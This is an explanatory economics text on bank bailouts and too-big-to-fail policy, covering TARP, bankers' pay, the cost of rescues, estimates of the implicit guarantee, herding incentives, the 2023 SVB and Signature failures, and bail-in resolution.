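Congress created that fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), in October 2008 and authorised up to $700 billion. The Treasury used $205 billion of this to buy preferred shares in banks. JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo got $25 billion each, Bank of America $15 billion, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $10 billion each. Bernanke told the inquiry that all but one of the most important firms under pressure that autumn had been at serious risk of failing.

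Hardly anyone at these banks had to take a loss in return for the aid. The government became an investor, but existing shareholders kept their shares and the lenders' money became safer. Lucas cites an estimate by the economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales that the aid to the largest banks raised the value of their shares and debts by $131 billion and cost taxpayers $25 billion to $47 billion.

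Citigroup soon needed more help. In November the government agreed to cover part of any losses on $306 billion of its assets. The commission's report used the quotation "Let the world know we will not pull a Lehman" as the heading for its account of this rescue. In January 2009 the government announced a similar guarantee for about $118 billion of Bank of America's assets, though the two sides never signed a final agreement. The two banks also received another $40 billion in TARP capital between them. By then Citigroup's shareholders had lost most of their money because the share price had fallen, but the government had not made losses a condition of its help.

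### What the executives kept

A firm's failure is supposed to punish its managers as well as its owners. Bear Stearns's chairman and Lehman's chief executive each lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak share prices of early 2007. Some commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the two firms' risk-taking, because the people in charge had lost so much from it.

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up the cash that the top five executives at each firm took out between 2000 and 2008, in January 2009 dollars.

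| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Total, including shares left after the collapse | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of holdings in the firm at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |

Both teams thus came out ahead by more than $650 million at Bear and more than $400 million at Lehman, not counting salaries. Shareholders who held their stock throughout lost most of their investment. Neither firm reclaimed any of the bonuses, even though the profits they were based on had turned into huge losses.

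The executives kept many shares they could have sold, so they evidently did not see the collapse coming. Bebchuk and his colleagues argue that managers who can cash out in good years have a reason to accept a higher chance of disaster later, though they do not claim to show that pay caused the risk-taking. If managers have that incentive, even a government that always let firms fail would deter them less than their paper losses suggest.

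### What the rescues cost

The banks repaid their TARP money, and the government made a profit. In its final accounts, the Congressional Budget Office (2024) puts the gain at $16 billion on the main programme for banks and $8 billion on the extra capital for Citigroup and Bank of America. TARP as a whole paid out $444 billion and cost $31 billion, because the government lost $15 billion on AIG, $12 billion on the car industry and $31 billion on mortgage programmes, which mostly consisted of grants.

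The rescues of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also look profitable on a cash basis. By 2014 the Treasury had paid them $187 billion and collected $245 billion, a surplus of $58 billion. Their dividends to the Treasury had reached $301 billion by late 2019, according to their regulator, the FHFA (2023).

*Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas, 2019) puts the cost of the rescues at $498 billion, or 3.5 percent of a year's national output. That includes $311 billion for Fannie and Freddie and $90 billion for TARP. The estimate uses fair value, meaning the market value, at about the time of the rescue, of what the government gave minus what it received.

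Suppose the government pays $100 for shares in a failing bank. The shares have a 70 percent chance of returning $110 and a 30 percent chance of returning only $20. On average they will return $83, so the government has given away $17. The true cost is higher, because the bad outcome would come in a depression, when taxpayers could least afford it. If the bank recovers, the government will record a profit of $10, even though it took a risk that no private investor would have taken at that price.

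As the economy recovered, estimates of TARP's cost fell. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate was $356 billion in April 2009 and $109 billion by early 2010, according to CRFB's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*.

Fair value is the better measure of what officials gave away, since they could not know how the rescues would turn out. But it depends on models and on the price of risk, which is very high in a panic. Cash accounts show what taxpayers got back, but they leave out the risk taxpayers took and the years they waited for the money. Neither measure includes the depression that the rescues may have prevented or any recklessness they encouraged later. The cash account for Fannie and Freddie is still unfinished, since the Treasury's right to buy most of their ordinary shares runs until September 2028, according to the Treasury Department (2026).

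## What an expected rescue is worth and what it does to risk-taking

A bank can profit from the prospect of a rescue without ever needing one. Lenders accept a lower interest rate if they believe the state will repay them should the bank fail, even though no law obliges it to. Economists call this belief an implicit guarantee. A bank with $1 trillion of debt saves $2.5 billion a year if its interest rate is a quarter of a percentage point lower.

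The IMF (2014), in a study of banks it calls "too important to fail", writes the extra interest that lenders charge for the risk of default as

q × [p × S + (1 − p) × L]

where q is the chance that the bank gets into distress in a given year, p is the chance that the government then rescues it, S is the share of their money that lenders lose in a rescue, and L is the share they lose without one. Suppose that q is 1 percent, L is 50 percent and rescued lenders lose nothing. With no hope of a rescue, lenders charge an extra 0.5 percentage points. If they think a rescue is as likely as not, they charge 0.25, and the bank saves its $2.5 billion.

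The saving depends on q as well as p. When banks look safe, a guarantee saves them little, however firmly lenders believe in it. If the bank uses its cheap funding to double its risk, q rises to 2 percent and lenders again charge 0.5 points, the same as they would charge a safer bank with no guarantee. Anyone comparing the two banks' borrowing costs would see no advantage, although the guarantee would now be worth $5 billion a year.

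### How economists estimate it

The simplest method is to compare the rates that large and small banks pay on their bonds. The IMF found that the largest banks in advanced economies paid about 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) less on average between 2003 and 2013. In the United States, the advantage appeared when the IMF compared large banks only with banks that had about as much debt relative to their capital. Large American banks had more such debt than other banks, and without this adjustment they paid higher rates for most of that decade, which some in the industry have cited to argue that the subsidy is negligible.

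A second method uses credit ratings. Agencies such as Fitch grade a bank on its own strength and also estimate how much help it would get from the government. Economists use the past relationship between ratings and bond rates to estimate how much the rating improvement from expected help lowers the bank's interest rate. But agencies change their assumptions slowly, and large investors interviewed for *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), a study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, gave ratings little weight.

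Option pricing lets economists value an expected rescue without comparing one bank with another. Shareholders own whatever is left after a bank has paid its debts, so a share resembles an option that pays off only if the bank's assets end up worth more than its debts. Economists can use the level and volatility of the share price to estimate how likely the assets are to fall short, and therefore what it should cost to insure the bank's bonds if no rescue were possible. They compare this with the price of a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. If the insurance should cost 1.5 percent of the bond's value a year but actually costs 0.9 percent, the expected rescue is worth 60 basis points a year.

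This method assumes that shareholders expect nothing from a rescue. But the owners of many American banks kept their shares in 2008, so share prices may already include some expected help. If they do, the method understates the value of the guarantee. Swap prices can also be unreliable in a panic.

The IMF applied the ratings and option methods to the largest banks in each region.

| | Option pricing, 2013 | Ratings, 2013 | Value to the largest global banks, 2011–12 |
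|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 basis points | 15 basis points | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 60 | 25 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 60 | 20 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 90 | 60 | $90–300 billion |

The dollar figures are very rough. For the United States, the ratings method alone gives either $15 billion or $70 billion, depending on which study one uses to convert a better rating into a lower interest rate. The government debt crisis of 2011 and 2012 raised q, which is probably a large part of why the European figures are high.

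### The trend since 2008

All three methods show the advantage growing during the crisis and shrinking afterwards, at least in the United States. Researchers disagree about how much of it is left.

GAO ran 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 to compare the bond rates of a bank with $1 trillion in assets and an otherwise similar bank with $10 billion. In every model the larger bank paid less in 2008 and 2009, but the estimated saving for 2008 ranged from 17 to 630 basis points. For 2013 the larger bank paid more in 30 models and less in 12, and the results ranged from 196 basis points less to 63 more. Much of the variation came from the definition of a large bank. In the models that used total assets, the larger bank paid more in 2013, while in those that only separated banks above and below $50 billion, it paid at least 161 basis points less.

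At least part of the decline in large banks' borrowing advantage came from banks looking safer, so the advantage could return when they stop looking safe. When GAO assumed that banks were as risky in 2010–2013 as they had been during the crisis, its analysis suggested that large banks might still have borrowed more cheaply. Similarly, the IMF estimated that the guarantee was worth 15 basis points to large American banks in 2013, but would have been worth 75 if they had been close to distress. GAO adds that stricter capital rules have made the advantage less likely to return.

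With more years of data, the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) concluded that the funding advantage had fallen since 2012 and was generally lower in countries that had gone further with new rules for handling failing banks, though it does not claim that the reforms caused the fall. The advantage remained at least as high as before the crisis and tended to rise during the pandemic. Liberty Street Economics' *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's blog, describes one of the evaluation's methods, which is based on the return that shareholders demand. Investors accepted 1.57 percentage points less a year from systemically important banks than from other large banks before the crisis, 2.37 points less between the crisis and the reforms of 2011, and 1.37 points less afterward. In a separate comparison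 with large non-financial firms, the advantage fell after the reforms in Europe and the United States but not in Asia.

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) reaches a more favourable verdict. It models six large American banks using their accounts and the prices of their debt, shares and share options. Before the crisis, these prices implied only about a 5 percent chance that the government would let such a bank fail. The chance then rose to around 10 percent and eventually to as much as 20 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). For a given risk of insolvency, borrowing in wholesale markets became about 170 percent more expensive for the banks. In the model, however, the chance of a rescue still averages about 87 percent.

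If rescued lenders lose nothing, the IMF's formula reduces to q × (1 − p) × L, and lenders charge only for the chance that no rescue comes. When that chance rises from 5 to 13 percent, they charge 2.6 times as much, so borrowing costs could nearly triple even though a rescue remained very likely.

The formula may also explain why the Financial Stability Board found an advantage no smaller than before the crisis. The board measured the whole saving, which depends on both p and q, while Berndt and colleagues tried to isolate p. Before 2007 investors thought big banks were almost riskless, so even a firm belief in rescue saved the banks little. If investors now think failure is more likely, a weaker belief in rescue could save the banks just as much. The evidence therefore seems consistent with a real fall in the expectation of rescue in the United States, from nearly certain to still very likely.

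*Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector* (2025) finds that when one of Canada's six largest banks becomes riskier, holders of its senior bonds, which the bank repays first, do not demand more interest. Holders of its subordinated bonds, which rank behind senior bonds, demand somewhat more.

The evidence from American banks' option prices is less encouraging. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo used these prices in *What Can Volatility Smiles Tell Us About the Too Big to Fail Problem?* to measure the risk of extreme losses. This risk rose persistently after the crisis, except at the banks that the 2010 Dodd-Frank reform law treats as systemically important. Investors may have taken the label as a promise of rescue. But those banks also face tighter supervision, which could have made them safer.

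### Other reasons why large banks borrow cheaply

Large banks might borrow at lower rates even if nobody expected a rescue. They lend in many regions and industries, so a local slump hurts them less. Their bonds also trade more often, and investors accept a lower rate on a bond they can sell quickly. The Philadelphia Fed's *Did Dodd-Frank End Too Big to Fail?* (2016) warns that large and small banks differ in so many ways that their rates may not be comparable. Studies disagree on whether size itself lowers a bank's costs. According to Siegert and Willison's *Estimating the extent of the 'too big to fail' problem* (2015), Davies and Tracey found in 2014 that large banks' cost advantages disappeared once they allowed for the guarantee. The IMF cites a 2013 study by Hughes and Mester that still found sizable advantages.

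Sudden news about government policy is a cleaner test because a bank does not become more diversified overnight. *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990) studied share prices after the Comptroller of the Currency's 1984 remarks about the 11 largest American banks. When the Wall Street Journal reported the remarks and suggested which banks he meant, those banks' shares rose by 1.3 percent, while shares of the banks left out fell. Continental Illinois's shareholders had just lost nearly everything, so investors were probably not counting on a rescue of shareholders. But shareholders could still gain, because cheaper debt raises a bank's profits for as long as it survives.

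Bond investors changed their behaviour too. Siegert and Willison describe a 2005 study by Morgan and Stiroh, which measured how much more interest a bank paid when its credit rating was one notch worse. Before the Comptroller's testimony, the extra interest was 14.5 basis points for every bank. Afterwards it was 40 for ordinary banks but only 15 for the banks he was thought to mean. This gap persisted in the 1990s, even after a 1991 law that should have made rescues of uninsured creditors less likely. The overall drop of 32 basis points in the favoured banks' rates was not statistically significant.

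In 2008, large financial firms' borrowing costs fell relative to those of smaller ones after the rescue of Bear Stearns and rose after Lehman's bankruptcy. In *The End of Market Discipline?*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2015) also examined American bonds from 1990 to 2012 and found that investors charged most financial firms more when they became riskier, but not the largest ones. The result held after they accounted for how easily the bonds traded. They found no such pattern outside finance, even though large companies there can be diversified too. Acharya and Anginer later found that the difference between large and small financial firms disappeared after 2012.

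The guarantee almost certainly accounted for part of the gap in borrowing costs, because the gap moved when officials spoke or a rescue failed to come. Diversification and easy trading may well explain some of the gap, but they cannot easily explain those movements.

### Whether protected banks take more risk

Cheap funding gives a bank a reason to grow. If a guarantee lets it borrow at 4 percent instead of 4.25, it can profit from a loan paying 4.1 percent that would otherwise lose money. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note based on an earlier version of Berndt and colleagues' research, says the prospect of a bailout no longer makes the largest banks expand rapidly in this way.

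It is less clear that a guarantee makes a bank more reckless, because it also gives the owners more to lose. Suppose that the owners of a bank with $1 trillion of debt would lose $30 billion if it failed. They can take a gamble with an 80 percent chance of earning an extra $10 billion and a 20 percent chance of ruining the bank. The expected gain is $8 billion and the expected loss is $6 billion, so they take it. Now suppose that a guarantee saves the bank $2.5 billion a year in interest and that investors value these savings at $25 billion. Failure would now cost the owners $55 billion, which raises the expected loss to $11 billion, so they turn the gamble down.

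But this calculation leaves out the lenders. If lenders with no guarantee expected the gamble and demanded one more percentage point of interest, the extra interest would cost the bank $10 billion, the entire prize. A guarantee removes that restraint. The second calculation also assumes that a rescue would wipe out the owners. If they expect to keep their shares, the guarantee gives them little reason to be careful.

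Evidence that size alone leads banks to take more risk is mixed. The IMF cites two American studies in which larger banks took more risk and a British one in which they did not. Research that compares banks with different chances of rescue is more informative.

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, studied German banks between 1995 and 2006. A bank in trouble is both riskier and more likely to receive help, so a correlation between risk and expected rescue would not show that expecting rescue makes banks take more risk. They therefore used regional political conditions, which influenced who got help and, they argue, affected risk only through rescues. A large increase in the expectation of rescue (two standard deviations) raised the probability that a bank would get into serious trouble from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. If they are right about politics, this is good evidence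 of moral hazard. However, most German banks are small savings or cooperative banks, and the effect could be different at a very large bank.

Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, used ratings to estimate each bank's chance of rescue across OECD countries. They found no sign that protection made banks take more risk, except at publicly owned ones, but banks that competed with protected ones took much more risk. This fits the argument that owners take fewer risks when they have more to lose. A bank whose rivals borrow cheaply must accept thinner profits, so its owners have less to lose from a gamble. If that is right, studies that test only protected banks for moral hazard will miss much of the damage.

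Duchin and Sosyura (2014) studied actual rescues in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, using data on banks' applications for TARP money. Banks that received it then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. They mostly did so within categories that the capital rules treated as equally risky, so their official capital ratios improved while their risk of default rose. In case the government had picked unusual banks, Duchin and Sosyura used banks' political connections, which helped determine who got the money.

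This result concerns banks that had already received help, and the new capital may have changed what those banks were able to do. But TARP also let shareholders keep their shares, so those who expected the same terms next time had less reason to fear another failure.

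## How firms gain protection by failing together

A small bank that fails alone can rarely expect the help a large one gets. It can expect more help if many other banks are failing at the same time, because closing it then does more collateral harm.

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, trace this to who is left to buy a failed bank. In their model, two banks of equal size each lend to one of two industries. Bankers can earn more from a bank's loans than outside investors can, so a failed bank might be worth 10 to another bank but only 6 to outsiders. If one bank fails, the survivor can buy it for about 6. The state puts the money towards repaying insured depositors, the loans stay with people who know how to manage them, and the failed bank's owners get nothing.

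If both banks fail, only outsiders are left to buy them, and selling to outsiders destroys 4 of value per bank. A rescue preserves that value, but the state must replace the sale price of 6 with emergency taxes or borrowing. If each 1 raised this way does 0.3 of damage to the economy, raising 6 does 1.8. That is less than 4, so the state rescues both banks.

### Why copying pays

Suppose two banks each have a 10 percent chance of failing, and the state rescues them only if both fail. If they lend to different industries and their risks are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time, so a failing bank has a one in ten chance of being rescued. If they lend to the same industry and always fail together, the state always rescues them.

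Let a rescue be worth 5 to a bank's owners, because the state takes half of a bank worth 10, and let buying a failed rival be worth g. Owners who copy their rival can expect 0.1 × 5. Owners who choose the other industry have a 1 percent chance of a rescue and a 9 percent chance of surviving while their rival fails. Copying therefore pays if

0.1 × 5 > 0.01 × 5 + 0.09 × g

that is, if g is below 5. A survivor that pays 6 for a bank worth 10 gains 4, so being different brings 0.41 on average and copying brings 0.5. Both banks choose the same industry. The 10 percent makes no difference to this choice. Whatever the chance of failure, copying pays when a rescue is worth more to the owners than the purchase of a rival.

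The chance that both banks fail has risen from 1 percent to 10 percent. Each still has a 10 percent chance of failing, so a supervisor who examined them one by one would find nothing wrong.

The state could prevent this if banks believed that it would never rescue them. Suppose that each bank owes its insured depositors 10. Rescuing both takes 20 of public money, and raising it costs the economy 6, so a pair of identical banks costs the economy 0.6 on average. If the banks expected no rescue, they would choose different industries, and the average cost would fall to about 0.32, including the rare cases when both failed and the state sold them to outsiders. But in those cases a sale would cost 10.4 (8 in lost value and 2.4 from raising the money still missing), while a rescue would cost only 6, so the banks would not believe that the state would refuse to rescue them.

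Small banks have more reason than large ones to copy other banks. A large bank can buy a small rival that fails, but a small bank can't afford to buy a large one, so it gains nothing by being the only survivor. The large bank is also rescued whether or not the small one fails. In the model, the large bank therefore tries to be different while the small one tries to follow it. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a 1987 study by Jain and Gupta of American lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. It found that regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large banks. This fits the model, though the regional banks may just have trusted the large banks' judgement.

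Firms can also make themselves more likely to fail together by owing one another money. When Russia restricted bank credit in early 1992, Russian firms ran up such large unpaid bills with each other that the failure of bad firms would have brought down good ones. That summer the central bank roughly doubled its direct credit within three months. Acharya and Yorulmazer think it plausible that the firms were partly gaming the government, although leaving bills unpaid also helped them get by without loans.

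### Help that reaches everyone

The rescues in that model go to particular banks. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) studies broader help, such as a cut in interest rates. Banks in its model gamble by relying on short-term debt, which lets them grow faster but leaves them short of cash if a shock hits before they can repay.

Low interest rates make it cheaper for such a bank to borrow again. They also cost savers money and lead healthy companies to invest in poor projects. The damage from poor projects is about the same no matter how many banks need help, so a central bank will accept it to save many banks but not to save a few.

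Suppose this fixed damage is 20 and each bank saved is worth 2, after deducting what savers lose. The central bank will cut rates if 30 banks are in trouble, but not if only 8 are. A banker who expects few others to gamble should be careful, because nobody will save him. If he expects 30 others to gamble, caution only costs him profit, because the central bank will cut rates anyway.

When banks in the model can choose how closely their risks match, they match them as closely as possible. Standard finance theory predicts the opposite, since investors value a firm that does well when the rest of the market does badly. Breaking up large banks doesn't help, because a hundred small banks need the same cut in interest rates as ten large ones with the same total short-term debt.

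Governments cannot easily tell which banks are in trouble, so if they gave banks money directly, some of it would go to banks that don't need it. A cut in interest rates mostly benefits banks that have to borrow. Farhi and Tirole find that the best response to a crisis always includes lower rates, and adds direct payments only if a large fraction of banks is affected. The cut also makes another crisis more likely, because it makes short-term debt cheaper and shows bankers that the central bank will lower rates when banks are in trouble.

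### How regulators treat weak banks in weak systems

Regulators seem to be more lenient when many banks are in trouble. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a review by Hoggarth, Reidhill and Sinclair of how governments handled 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002. When a single bank failed, the authorities usually looked for a private solution, and shareholders and sometimes uninsured creditors bore the losses. In a general crisis, they often guaranteed everyone's claims, and creditors rarely lost anything.

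In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç (2011) found that a government was less likely to take over or close a bank if the country's other banks were weak, after allowing for the bank's own capital and income. They compared individual banks because a general crisis differs from a single failure in many other ways. Their study followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. The rate of takeovers and closures was about 15 to 40 percent higher where the other banks' health was at the 75th percentile than at the 25th. A bad economy cannot easily explain this result, because it should produce more failures where banks are weak.

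The delays could be long. Banks that the government eventually took over or closed had been losing an average of 1.9 percent of their assets a year, which suggests that many had made losses for several years before it acted. Officials were more lenient where the government had a large budget deficit, so some were probably delaying because it could not afford to step in. Brown and Dinç found no sign that officials held back to protect other banks that had lent to the failing one, but they had only annual figures for these loans, which often last a single night.

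The effect was stronger for larger banks. This fits poorly with the idea that small banks gain the most from failing together, although the sample contained only the biggest banks in each country. Brown and Dinç also lacked reliable data on less visible help, such as emergency loans, and did not test whether banks had made similar bets to get lenient treatment.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature

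In March 2023, US officials protected the depositors of two banks that few people had considered too big to fail. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, was the country's 16th largest bank, and Signature Bank of New York was the 29th. About 88 percent of SVB's deposits and 67 percent of Signature's were uninsured when they failed, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025).

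Regulators closed SVB on Friday, 10 March, and at first the FDIC moved only the insured deposits to a new bank. Since 1991 the law has required the FDIC to resolve failed banks at the least cost to its insurance fund, which normally rules out paying uninsured depositors in full. The only way around this is the systemic risk exception, which requires a recommendation by two-thirds of each of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards and a decision by the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the President. On Sunday, as regulators closed Signature too, the Secretary invoked the exception for both banks, ending the threat to SVB's uninsured depositors after two days.

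SVB's depositors got their money back largely because other banks had the same weaknesses. Several other banks with large uninsured deposits were already struggling to pay customers who were withdrawing their money, in some cases because losses on their bonds limited how much they could borrow. Officials expected the runs to spread and businesses to miss their payrolls. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) notes that the two failures would have posed little risk to the economy on their own.

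On the same day, the Federal Reserve announced loans of up to a year for banks in general, so that they could pay depositors without selling bonds at a loss. About $74 billion was outstanding by 19 April, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*. In 2008 officials had used the systemic risk exception for programmes open to all banks, including healthy ones. Congress ended that in 2010 by limiting the exception to banks the FDIC has already taken over, but the Federal Reserve could still offer general support. Its loans closely resemble the help in Farhi and Tirole's model. They were worth most to banks that had bought long-term bonds with deposits that customers could withdraw quickly, and presumably worth little to cautious banks.

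GAO thinks protecting the depositors probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed within a week, and conditions had mostly settled by the end of March. But GAO could not separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the loans, or tell what would have happened without either.

The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) estimates that protecting the uninsured depositors cost $16.7 billion, down from the agency's March 2024 estimate of $19.2 billion. Other banks paid, because the law requires the FDIC to recover such losses from the industry. It charged 114 banking organisations based on their uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, excluding each one's first $5 billion. An organisation with $105 billion of these deposits would have paid about $34 million a quarter, or $265 million over the two years of the levy. Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled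 to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the FDIC owed nothing on a $1.71 billion claim by SVB's former parent company. The cost may therefore fall to about $15 billion, although an appeal could reverse the decision.

### Why the owners are a puzzle

In the copying example, owners choose the same industry because they collect part of the rescue, but the shareholders of SVB and Signature collected nothing. They might have gained before the banks failed if depositors had expected protection and so accepted lower interest or asked fewer questions. But depositors ran, which they would have had little reason to do if they had been sure of protection.

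Owners of similar banks did better, since the guarantee and the Federal Reserve's loans probably kept some of those banks open. Copying other banks can therefore still benefit a bank's owners, provided that their bank isn't among the first to fail. It is unclear whether any banker reasoned this way before 2023. The judge in the SVB case found that its officers had bought long-term bonds to raise the parent company's short-term earnings and share price, which also raised their own pay. The chief financial officer's cash bonus for 2021, about $1.4 million, was his largest at SVB. People with that incentive would have bought the bonds even if they had never thought about a rescue.

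Bankers have other reasons to imitate each other. Acharya and Yorulmazer describe a 1994 model by Rajan in which managers worry about their reputations, and bad results damage a manager's standing in the market less when everyone has them. Banks may also make the same mistake because they share poor judgement. Companies can even share a risk without noticing, for instance by relying on the same AI model. Competition discourages imitation, because banks that all lend to one industry drive down the interest they can charge there.

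The best evidence linking herding to rescues is indirect. Luengnaruemitchai and Wilcox, whose 2004 study Acharya and Yorulmazer cite, found that American banks chose more similar levels of risk in periods between 1976 and 2001 when the industry was short of capital. Rescues matter most in those periods, but a recession may also be affecting every bank in the same way. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledged in 2007 that there was no direct evidence that lenient treatment in crises causes banks to herd. In theory banks have a clear incentive to herd, and regulators do seem to reward it, but no one knows how many banks have acted on that incentive.

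### Making it pay to be different

One remedy is to leave the owners of rescued banks with a smaller share. In the example, copying is no longer profitable once the state takes more than 60 percent of a rescued bank, because the owners' share is then worth less than the 4 they could gain by buying a failed rival. But owners with a small stake may stop running the bank carefully. If they need at least half of it to stay careful, the state cannot take enough to discourage copying without making them careless. In 2023, however, the FDIC removed the owners entirely and ran both banks itself for a time, so owners may be easier to replace than the model assumes.

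The state can also make survival more rewarding by selling failed banks more cheaply or lending survivors the money to buy them. If this raised g from 4 to 6, being different would bring 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for copying. In a companion paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer conclude that a regulator should lend to the survivors rather than to the banks in trouble. But the survivors grow with each purchase and may become too big to fail.

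Farhi and Tirole would restrict the gamble directly, by capping a bank's short-term debt or requiring it to hold assets it can quickly turn into cash. If supervision is expensive, they would apply the rule only to the banks that officials would be most tempted to save.

Regulators could also charge each bank for what it adds to the risk of a joint failure. Suppose the two banks lent to different industries and the state still rescued both whenever they failed together. The average cost to the economy would be 0.28, compared with 0.6 when the banks are identical, so copying adds about 0.16 per bank. A charge of that size would exceed the 0.09 that each bank gains by copying. The regulator would collect it while the banks were healthy, without relying on a threat.

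The hard part is measuring how alike two banks are. Acharya and Yorulmazer assume that regulators cannot base rules on this. In practice, regulators could look at how closely banks' share prices move together, but a shared weakness may not show up in prices until a crisis. SVB had unusual customers, but banks that had nothing to do with start-ups also had uninsured deposits and losses on bonds. The FDIC's levy was a crude version of such a charge, since it rose with a bank's uninsured deposits. But the FDIC imposed it after the crisis, using 2022 figures that banks could no longer change, and the two failed banks did not have to pay.

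## Rules meant to make bank failure affordable

After 2008, governments focused less on sounding tough and more on lowering H, the collateral harm in the enforcer's rule. If a giant bank can fail while its customers keep their money and their payments go through, officials may prefer to let its owners and lenders take the loss. Ordinary insolvency procedures don't allow this because they freeze a company's debts, which for a bank include its customers' deposits. Britain put £137 billion of public money into its financial sector during the crisis because it had no credible alternative, according to the Bank of England (2023).

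The alternative is resolution, a legal procedure for winding down or restructuring a failing bank while its essential services continue. The international standard, the Financial Stability Board's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), dates from 2011 and lists twelve features that every country's procedure should have.

### A resolution step by step

The main tool for the largest banks is bail-in, which makes a failing bank's creditors absorb losses by cancelling their claims or turning them into shares. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* (2026) explains how this would work in Britain.

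Officials can begin a bail-in only after finding that the bank is failing or likely to fail and deciding that a bail-in is in the public interest. Because likely failure is enough, they can act before the money runs out. The Bank of England hopes to have three months to prepare, though a run could leave it much less time. An independent valuer estimates the losses.

The takeover would probably happen over a weekend. The Bank of England publishes a legal order that takes all the shares from their owners without payment, gives the voting rights to an administrator or to the Bank itself, and removes directors if necessary. By law, the bail-in does not count as a default, so the failing bank's trading partners cannot use it as a reason to cancel their contracts.

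Losses fall first on shareholders and then on holders of AT1 bonds, which are designed to be written off or converted into shares when the bank is in serious trouble. Other subordinated lenders come next, followed by the remaining creditors subject to bail-in. Insured deposits, customers' own securities, and certain wage and pension debts are exempt.

Suppose a bank with assets of 100 loses 8 on bad loans, and regulators want it to reopen with capital of 5.

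| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Deposits | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Short-term loans and everyday debts | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Loss-absorbing bonds | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| AT1 bonds | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capital | 5 | −3 | 5 |

The loss wipes out the shareholders' 5 and leaves a shortfall of 3. Covering the shortfall and rebuilding the capital takes 8. Cancelling the AT1 bonds provides 2, and the loss-absorbing bonds provide the other 6. Holders of the loss-absorbing bonds lose only a net 1, because they receive the new shares, which are worth 5 and make them the bank's owners.

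On Monday the bank opens with its deposits intact and its payments running. Within a month, it must produce a plan to fix whatever caused the failure. The Bank of England expects to finish the valuations and hand over the new shares within about six months, though a complicated case could take longer.

British law also requires that a bail-in leave no creditor worse off than insolvency would have. Suppose a hurried liquidation would raise 80 from the same assets. If depositors ranked first, they would get their 60, the everyday lenders 20 of their 22, and the bondholders nothing. The bail-in preserves 12 more in value by keeping the business together, so it can wipe out the owners and still meet this requirement.

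Resolution can punish a bank's owners and managers without interrupting its services because the bank can run without those particular people. Its branches, staff and computers stay in place while its ownership changes. British banks must also prepare for "the need to replace management deemed responsible for the firm's failure". Replacing managers does not recover bonuses already paid to them, which were substantial at Bear Stearns and Lehman.

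In principle, resolution could make large fines more credible too. If officials could replace the owners and keep the bank open, they would have less to fear from a ruinous fine, such as the $5 billion one in Werle's example. But if a conviction made the bank lose its licence, its services would stop, and new capital would not restore them.

### What the supporting rules add

Extra capital makes a large bank less likely to need resolution. The eight largest and most connected American banks must hold additional capital averaging 2.7 percent of their risk-weighted assets, on top of the ordinary requirement. This surcharge rises with a bank's importance to the system and its reliance on short-term funding, so a bank that raises H must hold more capital while it is still healthy. The rule doesn't depend on a threat to let the bank fail.

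Banks must have a minimum amount of loss-absorbing debt so that there is something to bail in. The international version of this rule for the largest banks is called total loss-absorbing capacity, or TLAC, according to Regulation Tomorrow. In Britain, a large bank needs enough capital and suitable debt to cover its losses and then rebuild its minimum capital. If the bank in the table had raised its 11 from uninsured depositors instead of bondholders, officials would have had to take 6 from people who could have withdrawn their money the week before. Bondholders whose bonds don't mature for years cannot do that, and British banks must tell them before they buy that they will rank below ordinary lenders.

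Wind-down plans address a bank's complexity, which otherwise leads officials to assume the worst about its failure. The bank must identify in advance which subsidiaries run its essential services and how to keep those services running. For a bank that operates in many countries, regulators from the main ones meet in crisis management groups to agree on a strategy, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Effective Resolution Regimes and Policies*.

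Separating retail banking from investment banking reduces how much of a failing bank officials have to save. Since 2019, Britain's largest banks have had to keep household deposits and everyday payments in a subsidiary with its own capital, apart from most investment banking. If the trading business fails, officials can protect the subsidiary without rescuing the rest. The separation helps less when the losses come from ordinary lending, as they did at Continental Illinois.

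### Reasons to doubt that officials would use it

Bail-in moves losses from taxpayers to investors, and officials may want to protect some of those investors too. If other banks own the failing bank's bonds, the bail-in spreads the damage it was supposed to contain. If ordinary savers own them, a government may find it as hard to take their money as to close the bank. Smaller banks mostly rely on deposits and may have few bonds to bail in.

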